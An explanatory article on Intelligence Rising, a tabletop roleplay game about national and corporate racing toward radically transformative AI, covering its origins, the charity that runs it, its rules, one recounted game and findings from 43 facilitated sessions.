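# Intelligence Rising: a roleplay game about the race to advanced AI, and the charity that runs it

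## Where the game came from and who runs it

Intelligence Rising is a roleplay game about a race to build very powerful artificial intelligence. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a small British charity, runs it. Players form small teams. Some play national leaders and their advisers, usually those of the United States and China. Others play chief executives and senior staff at technology companies, such as Alphabet (the parent of Google) or China's Tencent. Over about four hours, the teams invest in AI research, strike deals, pass laws and sometimes attack one another, while ten to fourteen years pass in the story.

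*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), hereafter the 43-game study, draws on games played from September 2020 to July 2024. It gives the game two purposes: to explore the range of plausible AI futures, and to make people aware of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI, which could devastate societies or end humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre where much of the early work took place, puts more weight on teaching. Its web page on the game, *Intelligence Rising*, lists three aims: making radical change from AI feel plausible to policy teams and students, passing on lessons from AI governance research, and studying how these audiences think about the subject.

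Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool, but argue that it is also useful for exploring the future because players may try almost anything. A teaching game works if players leave with a better grasp of the problem, but a game that explores the future works only if its events bear some relation to what could happen outside the game.

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, in which a guided group of people play roles and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. It is more involved than a decision game, in which participants spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt and their answers usually don't affect the scenario. It is less involved than a full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan. A tabletop exercise is small enough for one person to run. This facilitator decides what the players' actions lead to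 and narrates the results, so the exercise depends a good deal on how much the facilitator knows about AI, business and international relations.

The game builds towards radically transformative AI (RTAI), its most advanced technology. The term comes from a 2022 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, who graded AI by comparing it with earlier inventions. "Transformative" AI would change society about as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did. RTAI would change it as deeply as farming or the steam engine, the technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions. RTAI is defined by its effects, so it could be more than one kind of machine. In the game it can be artificial general intelligence, which here means an agent that pursues its own goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of very capable systems, each doing particular tasks.

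### Why roleplay

Armies have taught strategy with wargames since the Prussians developed them in the late eighteenth century, and businesses, medical schools and politics courses have their own versions. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compared roleplay with other ways of thinking about the future of AI. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to put AI in a robot body. Specialists produce careful arguments but poor predictions. Surveys record what experts believe but not why. In nearly all of these, the audience doesn't take part. In roleplay, experts and non-experts work through a scenario together, and Avin concluded that realistic roleplay of this kind was getting too little attention. Avin also warned that gaps in the group's knowledge can derail a session, and that the quality depends heavily on the facilitator and the participants.

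Avin says this survey led directly to Intelligence Rising. Avin had published an article under the survey's title in 2019, when trial games were already under way, so the survey is a better explanation for the decision to build a proper game than for the first experiments.

A more formal case followed. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, set out five conditions under which roleplay is a suitable method. They took the first three from Edward Parson, who had written on what one can learn from a game, and the other two from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong:

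1. Key outcomes depend on the decisions of several actors who respond to one another.
2. The options open to those actors are unclear or poorly known.
3. Many complex organisations may have to work together.
4. Large changes are likely.
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

The designers had good reasons to think AI qualified. It involves several governments and companies, each with a long and vague list of possible moves, which produces far more combinations than one expert can think through. A forecaster can extend current trends when the changes ahead are small, but a change on the scale of electricity breaks those trends. Conflict helps in a more practical way, because opponents push each other into ideas that nobody would have had alone. These unusual cases are a large part of what the designers hoped to find.

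Most of the conditions, though, describe problems on which other methods do badly, which does not establish that roleplay does well. As evidence that it does, Avin and colleagues cite forecasting experiments from a 2011 encyclopedia entry by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong. Some participants had to predict decisions in a conflict by imagining themselves in the other person's position, and experts and novices alike did very badly. Others played the protagonists and dealt with one another directly, and the decisions these groups reached matched the real ones much more often. The proposed explanation is that one person cannot follow the moves and countermoves of several people with different aims, whereas a group produces them by interacting. The 2020 paper reports no accuracy rates, so a reader cannot tell from it how large the improvement was or how often the role-players were still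 wrong.

Even a large improvement would not automatically carry over to AI. The experiments concerned decisions that real people had already made, so researchers could check the answers, which nobody can yet do for a story about the next decade of AI. Errors can also build up over a game, because each round starts from the results of the one before. A typical game of Intelligence Rising has five to seven rounds of two years each. If each round had an 80% chance of matching reality, which is a generous assumption, and the rounds were independent, a five-round game would match reality in every round about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a seven-round game about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

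Playing a president may show how presidents behave under pressure, but not how fast research will go or whether a new system will be safe. The designers' assumptions and the dice determine those. Avin and colleagues say they sped up AI progress, partly for drama and partly because nobody can realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100, and they list the fast timeline among the game's limitations. Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported, "to our chagrin", that the fast version had turned out surprisingly accurate. This supports the designers' assumptions, but it is not evidence that roleplay can forecast.

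Playing a role also biases people's judgement. In their 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 study in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people identical data and got significantly different forecasts depending on the role each person was playing. In a 1995 study by Babcock and colleagues, players interpreted the same briefing material differently according to their role. Avin and colleagues treat these findings as a reason to use large and varied groups. The bias may help a game reproduce the way a real ministry or company, with its own interests, interprets events, but it doesn't help someone who wants a sober estimate of what AI will do.

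The remaining claim is more modest and probably better: playing through an unlikely story for a few hours may make it easier to take seriously, even if it never comes true. People tend to dismiss predictions that don't match their own, even when they would readily accept the same event once it had happened. Avin and colleagues give the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's election and the attack on Pearl Harbor as examples of the "unthinkable".

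### From a trial exercise to a designed game

The first exercise took place in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that closed in 2024, tried out an AI strategy roleplay with Shahar Avin of CSER. According to CSER, the three played it while Avin was visiting Oxford, and it "did not end well". CSER credits Avin with conceiving the game, inspired by the Oxford session, while the 43-game study credits all three with first exploring the idea. Some accounts say development began in 2018, which is compatible with the 2017 date if sustained work on the still unnamed project began the year after the first exercise.

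For about two years the games were free-form. Avin developed them at CSER with James Fox, an Oxford researcher who went on to a doctorate in computer science, and Gruetzemacher, whose doctoral dissertation was on forecasting transformative AI. Players chose their roles, which ranged from presidents and generals to company heads, campaigners and United Nations officials, and could attempt whatever they liked. By early 2020 the team had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. In one Cambridge game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in the year 2035, with unemployment at 17.1%, a population mostly content thanks to a universal basic income, and China about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars. The press in the game reported that someone had built artificial general intelligence, and cited sources whose confidence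 that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

Sessions like that were popular with players, but each had its own cast and plot, so Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across them. The outcome of every action also depended on the facilitator's view of the world. In September 2019, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher held a five-day design workshop at FHI with Eran Dror and the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg to give the game a fixed structure. They produced the first tabletop version, which had set teams and a chart of AI technologies to research. According to CSER, the added structure made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

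A second workshop at FHI followed in February 2020, the same month as the New York conference where the 2020 paper appeared. After the pandemic arrived, the team turned to an online version and began testing it in April, using mainly Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. Lara Mani, Markus Salmela, Eran Aviram and Craig Chirouaki-Lewin joined around this time, as the team sought more expertise in risk communication and game design. The first game in the 43-game study took place in September 2020. The team kept developing the online version for roughly another year. In-person sessions returned in 2022, though players still brought laptops or phones to use the digital materials.

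CSER now counts five versions: the online game, the tabletop game, an educational board game, a free-form roleplay for large groups, and another for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The game got its name when Avin won a seed grant and began working with people at several institutions. The name is now slightly confusing because a 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*. According to the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) page, the film follows prominent thinkers through a wargame by Marc Warner. Warner is not among the contributors named in the 43-game study.

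### The charity and its money

Grants and donations paid for the early work. The 2020 paper acknowledges a grant to Avin from the Long Term Future Fund, then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. The 43-game study lists initial funding from the same fund and a later donation from Ramana Kumar. Some clients also paid for their sessions, but roughly half of the games in the study were free. Facilitators received a fixed rate for the paid games, although they often waived it.

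This loose collaboration gained a legal entity on 7 November 2022, when the Charity Commission for England and Wales registered Technology Strategy Roleplay as charity number 1200928. Its official working name is "Intelligence Rising". The Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, lists it as a charitable incorporated organisation of the "foundation" type, in which normally only the trustees have a vote. Its stated purposes are to educate the public, "particularly current and future decision makers", about the impact and governance of transformative technologies through workshops and other training, and to promote research that supports this. The charity ran the game for its first year or more without owning it, until the individual contributors transferred the game's materials and intellectual property to it in 2024.

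The charity's three trustees, Avin, Peter Glenday and Jessica Bland, have all served since October 2022. According to a Charity Commission summary from December 2025, the charity pays none of them and has two volunteers and no trading subsidiary. No employee has a package worth more than £60,000. Technology Strategy Roleplay also recruits outside contributors through a sign-up form, *Contributor Expression of Interest for Intelligence Rising*, on which applicants say how much time they could give. The form mentions paid engagements at charity rates and training for facilitators.

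The figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history Technology Strategy Roleplay* page. As of March 2026, the latest figures on the register ran to 5 April 2025. The surplus is the difference between the other two columns.

| Period | Income | Spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to April 2024 | £231,690 | £192,550 | £39,140 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | £306,500 | £220,110 | £86,390 |

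The first period covers about 17 months and the second only 12, so comparing the totals understates the charity's growth. Average monthly income rose from about £13,600 to £25,500, and monthly spending from about £11,300 to £18,300. The register has no figure for government contracts or grants in either period, and its totals do not separate workshop fees from donations. Over both periods, the charity took in about £125,500 more than it spent, which is nearly seven months of spending at the later rate. The charity is still very small. A budget of £220,000 a year would cover at most a handful of full-time salaries, before travel, venues or further work on the game.

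## How a game is played

The 43 games in the study largely followed the rules of the online version, even when the players met in person. A game usually has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and a large technology company from each country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in the earlier free-form games, players who had no advanced AI research of their own and no authority over anyone else's could do little and rarely changed the outcome.

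### One turn

Each two-year turn takes about half an hour to play. The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give the basic rules. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. Teams plan in their own "headquarters" and negotiate with one another. In the first turn they have ten minutes to get into character and settle on a strategy.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. At least one has to be public.
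3. Each team divides its "AI talent", which represents its researchers, among projects. It can do this openly or in secret.
4. The facilitator works out the results of everyone's choices together, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain, and tells the players what has happened to the world.

Teams choose their actions each turn without knowing what the others have chosen, so a government has to decide what to do before it sees whether a company has kept a promise. If the company breaks the promise, the government's next chance to act may come two years later in the story.

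A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so a US team facing a disinformation scandal, a close election and a Chinese cyberattack has to leave one of them alone or persuade a company to deal with it. One of the two actions must be public, so only one can be secret, though the team can also hide its research.

Teams have to assign all of their AI talent every turn, so a team that wants to stop making AI more capable must give its researchers other work, such as safety research or products that use existing technology.

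The slides allow for four to six turns, or two to three hours of play. Introductions and a closing discussion take up the rest of the session.

### Research, products and harms

The technology tree has two lanes. One covers language and the ability to model the world. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and research at the fourth leads to the two forms of RTAI: artificial general intelligence (AGI) and CAIS.

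Players see the technologies as cards. The slides include three examples from the first level of the language lane. "General Language Model" is a research paper and adds one point of AI talent. "Prompt Continuation" is a product and adds one point to the team's budget. "Automated Propaganda" is a capability and adds one point of soft power. Completing a paper makes new products and capabilities available, so teams do basic research before they gain money and influence from it.

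Research also makes a team better at research, because papers attract talent, which produces more papers. The designers had DeepMind in mind, the Alphabet-owned laboratory whose concentration of researchers was attracting more in 2019. A team that falls behind can try to recruit abroad or poach from a rival, but that uses up a policy action. In later games "talent" stood for data and computing power as well as people. Computing power caused so many disputes that the designers added a separate rule for it at a participant's request.

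New products also bring "concerns", harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can use their actions to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and generate concerns unless governments regulate early or invest in anticipating them.

Unresolved concerns lower global stability, a score that starts at 7 out of 10. Hostile acts between the United States and China lower it too. If it reaches zero, everyone loses. A company keeps the income from its product, but the damage lowers a score that all the teams share. Avin and colleagues built the structured game partly to explore whether states would "pick up the tab" for harms caused by their own leading companies.

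### Power, dice and judgement

Each team has four main scores. Soft power helps the team shape public opinion, attract talent and pass laws. The team uses hard power for military action and cyber power for hacking or defending itself. Its budget can strengthen the other scores or pay for new staff. When players propose a policy action, they say what they want to do and often how many points they are committing to it.

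The facilitator then decides what the action would involve and how difficult it is. In the slides, a roll of 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success, so one die succeeds a third of the time. In the 2020 version of the game, a team rolled one die for each point of talent on a project. If one success is enough, two dice give a 56% chance, three give 70% and four give 80%, so each extra die adds less.

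When a government tries to take over a company, the facilitator chooses which contests to hold and the dice settle each one. If the US government tries to nationalise Alphabet, for example, the facilitator may first ask for a roll against the country's internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress. The company may also be allowed to set its soft power against the government's, to represent a legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators handled nationalisation differently, and also differed over how to judge the safety of advanced AI. The same move could therefore have better odds in one game than in another.

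US elections work in a similar way and take place every two turns, or every four years in the story. The facilitator rolls dice but takes account of events such as unemployment, unrest, foreign interference and the state of the economy. If the presidency changes hands, the same players have to represent the new president, who may have no interest in the old one's treaties. The Chinese team faces no elections, so it can plan for the whole game with more confidence.

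### Treaties, victory and defeat

Players can sign any treaty they can agree on. Some facilitators then use a defection check, in which they privately ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the players have put effort into verification, for example by arranging inspections, so they have a reason to discuss details they might otherwise skip. The check also reminds every party, as it signs, that it could break its word.

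A team can win in two ways:

- One of its four scores is at least three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- It develops AGI or CAIS safely.

Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team deploys RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

The first route to victory encourages teams to build up power even if they don't plan to use it. It also gives rivals one turn to react, so a growing lead tends to cause a crisis before it wins the game.

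The second route ends in a safety check. Earlier safety research improves a team's chances, but usually doesn't remove the need to roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a die roll typically shapes the ending even when a treaty has held and the players have verified the system with great confidence. In almost all games, the facilitator offers the team a chance to delay deployment before the roll.

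If several teams deploy RTAI in the final turn, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for all of them. If two teams each have an 80% chance of success and the rolls are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 64%. A company can therefore be fairly confident in its own safety work and still make the world more dangerous by deploying its own system.

### How the rules have changed

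The free-form games had almost none of this structure. Each turn covered one or two years, the story could start as late as 2028, and the facilitator sometimes used a random number generator to settle results. Avin and colleagues advised players to be realistic without being too cautious. They suggested that about one action in ten should be one that players thought their character had only a 10% chance of taking. Afterwards, the facilitator revealed any secrets, and the players discussed how well they had served their characters' goals and where they disagreed with the facilitator's decisions.

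The structured game in the 2020 paper had eight fixed roles. Each government had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory. This version introduced the technology tree and a score for "world chaos", a forerunner of global stability. As AI advanced, players had too many research options. Some chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough, while others aimed for a single distant technology. The online version replaced the original tree with the two simpler lanes and added concerns and formal conditions for winning and losing.

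In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to reflect the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain its rules, but they considered the change important enough to exclude every game that used it from their study. The 43 games they studied run to July 2024, so the two versions must have been in use side by side for some time. The study's findings may therefore not hold for the current game. Earlier government players often struggled to think of good policies, and a tree of ready-made options could change that, though the designers have not yet reported whether it does.

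Players have made their own versions too. *AGI development role playing game*, a guide based on a session of Intelligence Rising, adds a team for the AI alignment community, the people trying to make AI systems act as intended. It also gives each team secret goals, resources and weaknesses.

The companies in the game have changed with the industry. The first games used Alphabet and Tencent, and some later ones used Microsoft or Baidu instead. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, teams could play OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek directly, with Google or another company added for larger groups. This partly fixes a weakness that Gruetzemacher and colleagues had admitted in their study, which was that the game concentrated on big corporations while smaller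 companies were building many of the best AI products.

The March 2025 version still had cards and dice. A full game took four to five hours and a shortened one about three, though Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts at a shorter version did not work. He also said online players tended to lose interest or answer emails. In the earlier study, the facilitators found players more creative in person, partly because teammates could argue around a table. They also found the story easier to follow without dozens of private messages and several simultaneous video calls.

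### The Singapore Agreement

The facilitator and players of one online game later published their recollections of it. The game most likely took place on Saturday 27 February 2021. Gruetzemacher ran a free remote session for a training programme that day, according to the study's list of games. Two people played the US government, and one person each played China, Alphabet and Tencent.

The China player had played before and spent heavily on secret moves from the first turn. China rolled badly in both of the first two turns, but its investments still brought recurring benefits, and it built up a large lead in cyber power. Alphabet assigned its researchers to new products and spent money on hiring more. China also spent 4 soft power to press the United States and Alphabet to share their technology.

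Meanwhile, the US players wanted to stop the race. Over three turns, or six years in the story, they negotiated a treaty that all four teams signed. They called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they did most of the talking. The United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. The rules required researchers to work on something, and safety projects gave them an alternative to making AI more capable.

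The treaty had no arbiter and did not bind companies outside the four teams, such as OpenAI and Sony. The facilitator controlled those companies, and they carried on with their research. Alphabet and Tencent both spent soft power trying to persuade them to stop, but did not fully succeed. An earlier draft would also have banned China from hacking and reduced its cyber power by 1, but the China player left that line out of a revised draft, and the US player, who had to sign before the turn ended, didn't notice.

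China then came close to winning the game through its lead in cyber power. To catch up, the US players agreed not to stop Alphabet from researching autonomous cyber weapons, which the treaty banned. Alphabet went further and researched "agentive human-level decision making", which unlocked the card for AGI. The Alphabet player reasoned that someone would probably build AGI anyway, and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety work.

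Alphabet's player would have preferred to do this in secret but had not understood how secret research worked, and once the talent was in place it was too late to hide the project. The facilitator later said that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep the project secret, but that the move had come as a surprise. By the time a US player realised what was happening, the United States had used both of its actions and about two minutes remained. That player thought of sending the army into Alphabet only after the chance had passed.

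The breach caused riots in the United States and helped a populist Republican win the presidential election. China, which could now present itself as the defender of the treaty, used a public action to attack Alphabet. It spent 3 hard power on a strike against the company's headquarters in California and 7 cyber power on damaging its servers and blocking an American military response. The strike left Alphabet with one point of talent.

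The US players then offered to submit to a Chinese-led coalition. The facilitator gave this a low chance of success under the new president, and the roll failed. So the United States defended Alphabet while the company made its last attempt at AGI. Alphabet had one point of talent, so it rolled one die, with a one-in-three chance of success if the usual target applied. That roll also failed, and even a success would not have shown whether the system was safe.

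The United States also retaliated with nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy China's technology companies and cyber forces, but China had already spread its cyber operations around the world and kept its lead. It chose to develop CAIS and spent years checking that the system was safe before deploying it. For the safety check, the facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, which allows odds in steps of 10%. The roll succeeded, and China used the technology to establish communist rule over the world. Under the rules this was a victory for China, even though the story included a nuclear attack and left the United States close to collapse.

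Afterwards, the players disagreed about how realistic they had been. One US player wondered whether they had been imitating a real administration or playing an altruist who had sneaked into the White House. The China player thought making friendly gestures while secretly building power resembled Chinese diplomacy, but suspected real Chinese officials would care more about their positions at home. The speed of China's attack shocked the Alphabet player, because nobody had punished the companies outside the treaty for similar research.

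The same US player complained that the rules offered no way for everyone to win. Either one team would win or all would lose, so the player had sought cooperation early on only because it seemed like a good thing to do. The player wanted a version in which the whole world could win. The complaint is mostly fair. More than one team can deploy safe RTAI in the final turn, but a treaty that permanently stops dangerous research does not count as a victory for anyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. The rules also do not specify whether losing to a rival is better than losing along with everyone else. The US player decided that losing to a rival was better, but only after helping Alphabet to break the agreement.

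## What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns across 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. They relied mainly on the memories of the three people who had run the games. Avin facilitated 20 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. All three helped design Intelligence Rising and are authors of the study.

Facilitators had filled in the team's record form for only 17 of the games. The form asked for the story of the game, from early to end stages, and a ranking of eleven themes such as espionage and competition for researchers. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, had not facilitated any of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games as a reminder, and each then made a separate list of answers to three questions:

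- What do decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years?
- Which storylines, strategies and behaviours kept recurring?
- How had running the game changed the facilitator's own views?

Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers into clusters and labelled them.

Writing the lists separately kept the facilitators from influencing one another at that stage. But they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years, and according to the study, their reflections are not independent. The facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. People recalling dozens of four-hour games probably remember a nuclear strike better than a quiet treaty, and most games had no form to correct for this.

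Gruetzemacher and colleagues give almost no counts. They mostly describe frequency in words:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies race one another when all research is public | Almost always |
| Governments race through companies that they back or fund | Most games |
| Governments race each other directly, often by nationalising companies | A large minority of games |
| The side that is behind attacks to stop the leader reaching RTAI | Quite a few games |
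| Teams agree to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly | A few games |
| At least one party defects from such an agreement | Usually |
| The facilitator offers a team the chance to delay deploying RTAI | Almost all games |
| A team delays because of imminent safety concerns | Never |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | A few games |

Some of these events were free choices by the players, while others follow more or less directly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out several effects of the rules, but they do not go through their findings systematically and did not compare games with and without a particular rule. Readers therefore mostly have to infer which events came from the rules and which from the players.

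### Racing first, safety later

Companies in the game recruit researchers, poach them from rivals and favour projects that will speed up later research. They also spend much time telling both their own government and the rival one how important AI safety is. As RTAI gets close, they put most of their researchers on advancing AI and either ignore safety or try to get governments to pay for it. Then they rush through the missing safety research just before deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical.

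Much of the racing comes from the game's rules, which reward a company for getting ahead and staying there, so a company that declined to race would be playing badly.

The late safety work looks more like a real choice. A company can assign researchers to safety on any turn, but this slows its own progress while everyone shares the benefits. Real companies face the same temptation to put safety off. It may be stronger in the game, though, because players know roughly when the session will end, and after that they have no reputation to protect.

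*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a much simpler game, in which anonymous pairs of participants played rival companies that could develop technology safely or unsafely in each round. Whoever made the most progress achieved "technological supremacy". The game lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, so players could not plan around a known final round. The result in the title suggests that the pressure to cut corners does not depend on Intelligence Rising's rules or facilitators. But this experiment also rewarded whoever got furthest, so it can't show how people behave without a prize for coming first.

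### Theft and attack

Players use cyber power for espionage from the start, and by the end of the game it is often decisive. A team occasionally wins outright through its lead in cyber power. More often, one side leads in hacking and the other in AI research, and the better hackers steal the research. Companies and governments sometimes pool their cyber power for defence, but an attack can still succeed on a dice roll. A theft in the final turn can put two sides within reach of RTAI, and victims often discover only then that years of successful work may have been wasted.

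The rules encourage this by making cyber power a route to victory and letting teams use it in secret. The facilitators found that a military build-up could be less destabilising, perhaps because rivals could see it happening. Players also contributed by neglecting defence, although they had only two policy actions per turn and always had something else to do with them.

The game also makes it fairly easy to guess who is responsible, since there are usually only four teams. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. Intelligence Rising may therefore make retaliation look simpler than it would be.

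The facilitators worry most about attacks by the side that is losing the race. Usually a government and its allied company try to stop the other side's RTAI project by hacking it or attacking it with military force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the attackers feel justified because a rival's RTAI could threaten their country's survival as an independent state. Several projects with very strong safety work failed because of such attacks. Military conflict never improved an ending, and it generally made safe deployment less likely by destroying data centres, killing or scattering researchers, and giving the survivors a reason to hurry.

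The rules probably matter a great deal here. A team that is about to lose has little to gain from restraint, because the game treats losing to a rival as no better than everyone losing. A real government in that position would still have a reason for restraint, because it would have a country to protect.

A small experiment with AI players shows how much a stated objective could matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot yet establish the cause. Every team in Intelligence Rising also has an explicit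 way to win, which raises the question of whether having that objective contributes to the attacks in the game.

Another RAND exercise suggests that the rules are only part of the explanation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a US company asked for government support, saying it had already crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

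These participants had to make a recommendation rather than win a game, and some still favoured aggressive measures. But they also debated whether being first would matter at all. The rules of Intelligence Rising largely settle that question, because a team that deploys safe RTAI wins.

### Broken agreements and the missing delay

When teams agree to slow down or work together and the facilitator runs a defection check, usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity tries to cheat. Players rarely prioritize audits of AI laboratories, though audits might have caught the cheating.

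The check itself may cause some of these defections, because it reminds players that they could cheat and gives them an easy way to do it. "At least one" is also an easy threshold to meet. If four parties decide independently and each has an 80% chance of complying, all four comply only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so a treaty can fail more often than not even when most parties are honest.

The most striking result is that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator offered the option to delay in almost every game, and many of the players already knew about the risks. This result is harder to attribute to the facilitator, because offering the option came close to suggesting that the team wait.

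In the Singapore Agreement game, which was probably one of the 43, China spent years checking its system before deploying it. If that game was included, Gruetzemacher and colleagues presumably mean that no team with a system ready to deploy held it back out of fear, not that no team planned time for safety work.

They also found that games often went better when players paused AI development *before* reaching AGI or CAIS. The two findings are compatible, because an early pause usually involves several teams, while the delay is a decision for one team that is about to win. The study does not spell this out, but some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose two teams are ready to deploy, and each system has a 60% chance of being safe. More research would raise that to 90%. Assuming independent rolls, the chance that both systems are safe is:

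- 36% if both teams deploy now
- 54% if one team waits and the other doesn't
- 81% if both wait.

A team that waits alone makes a good outcome for the world more likely but risks letting its rival win. If both wait, neither falls behind. An early pause is also easier to accept because nobody has a winning system yet.

Pauses look good partly because of the game's rules. Teams that have not deployed RTAI can't fail its safety check, and they have more time to improve their odds of passing it. Groups that agree to pause may also be more cooperative in other ways, which would improve the ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the pauses "perhaps less realistic". The games support the idea that an early, shared pause is easier than a last-minute delay by one team, but they can't show how much a pause would reduce real-world danger.

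### Slow governments and a careful China

Government players tend to deal with problems after they appear. Some are still working on misinformation or data rules while companies are automating many jobs or closing in on RTAI. The slow response nearly always lowers global stability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Sometimes a government acts firmly on safety early and then moves on to other goals.

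The designers intended passive governments to fall behind, but the passivity itself came from the players. They could have regulated early or invested in predicting new problems, and usually did neither, or did too little. However, they had only two actions for every two years of the story, while a real ministry can work on misinformation and advanced AI at the same time. Many players also had no experience of making policy.

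US elections also take up a lot of the government's attention, and teams sometimes spend their actions on getting re-elected. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupts the agreements the US has made and tends to end badly. The rules leave it to the players to decide how a new president behaves, and the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from one party's president to the other's. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was happening in reality. The comparison is reasonable, but the games reflect how players imagine Republicans as much as how Republicans govern.

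China comes across as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. Players representing China and its technology company often sit together and plan as one team, without anyone telling them to. The facilitators also found that China could nationalise companies more easily, which helped it coordinate safety work.

Much of this comes from assumptions in the game. China faces no elections, and nationalisation takes extra checks in the United States. A US team with a 70% chance of passing each of two such checks has a 49% chance of passing both. These may be fair assumptions about the two countries, but the games don't provide evidence for them.

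China's care over safety came more from the players' choices. But the players were mainly from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable playing China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that even confident players may not portray a country accurately. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do, though it shows that these players did not automatically treat China as the reckless side.

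Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, often features in the games. In about a third of the more recent ones, China invaded the island to seize its chip factories, mainly to gain access to computing power. This set Western companies back significantly but did not stop AI progress. The players chose to invade, but the size of the setback depended on the facilitators' assumptions about factories elsewhere. They had assumed that a new plant in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027, and later learned that 2028 was more likely.

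### What the game got right and missed

The fast technology tree matched AI progress up to 2024 better than its designers had intended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare individual cards with real events, so a reader can't check how close the match was. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on every capability and computing question due to be settled in 2024 or 2025. The designers had deliberately made the tree's timeline too fast, so it would naturally do well by comparison, and it was partly luck that it got the pace roughly right.

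The game was worse at predicting who would lead. The facilitator introduced start-ups only as occasional shocks, although in reality they were building many of the best systems. The designers expected companies that release open models, such as France's Mistral, to rise, but found this hard to represent in the game. They did not specifically anticipate the surge of interest in ChatGPT.

The mistake is smaller than it first appears, because start-ups needed money and computing power from the giants. OpenAI had partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Alphabet and Amazon. But it does affect the findings on cooperation, because a treaty among four teams leaves out other companies that could keep developing AI on their own. Agreements may therefore be even harder to maintain in reality than in the game.

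Progress up to 2024 tested only the early part of the technology tree. The study's most alarming findings are about what states would do when a rival was about to deploy RTAI, which had not yet been tested.

### What the facilitators now think

Running the games made the facilitators more worried about an AI race, especially one that leads to war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", particularly under an agreement that lets Western countries keep their autonomy and values. They strongly prefer Western values but consider this outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

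The facilitators now think that a promise of this kind, protecting both democratic and non-democratic governments, is often necessary for a good ending. They don't know how to make it credible. If China built RTAI first, for example, it might break the promise afterwards. The two sides might have to build safeguards into their systems and inspect each other's most sensitive research. The facilitators also concluded that changing the incentives of governments and companies matters more than giving them information.

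It is hard to know how much of this came from the game. ChatGPT appeared during the same four years, and all three facilitators worked on AI professionally. They had also written the rules of the game they were observing.

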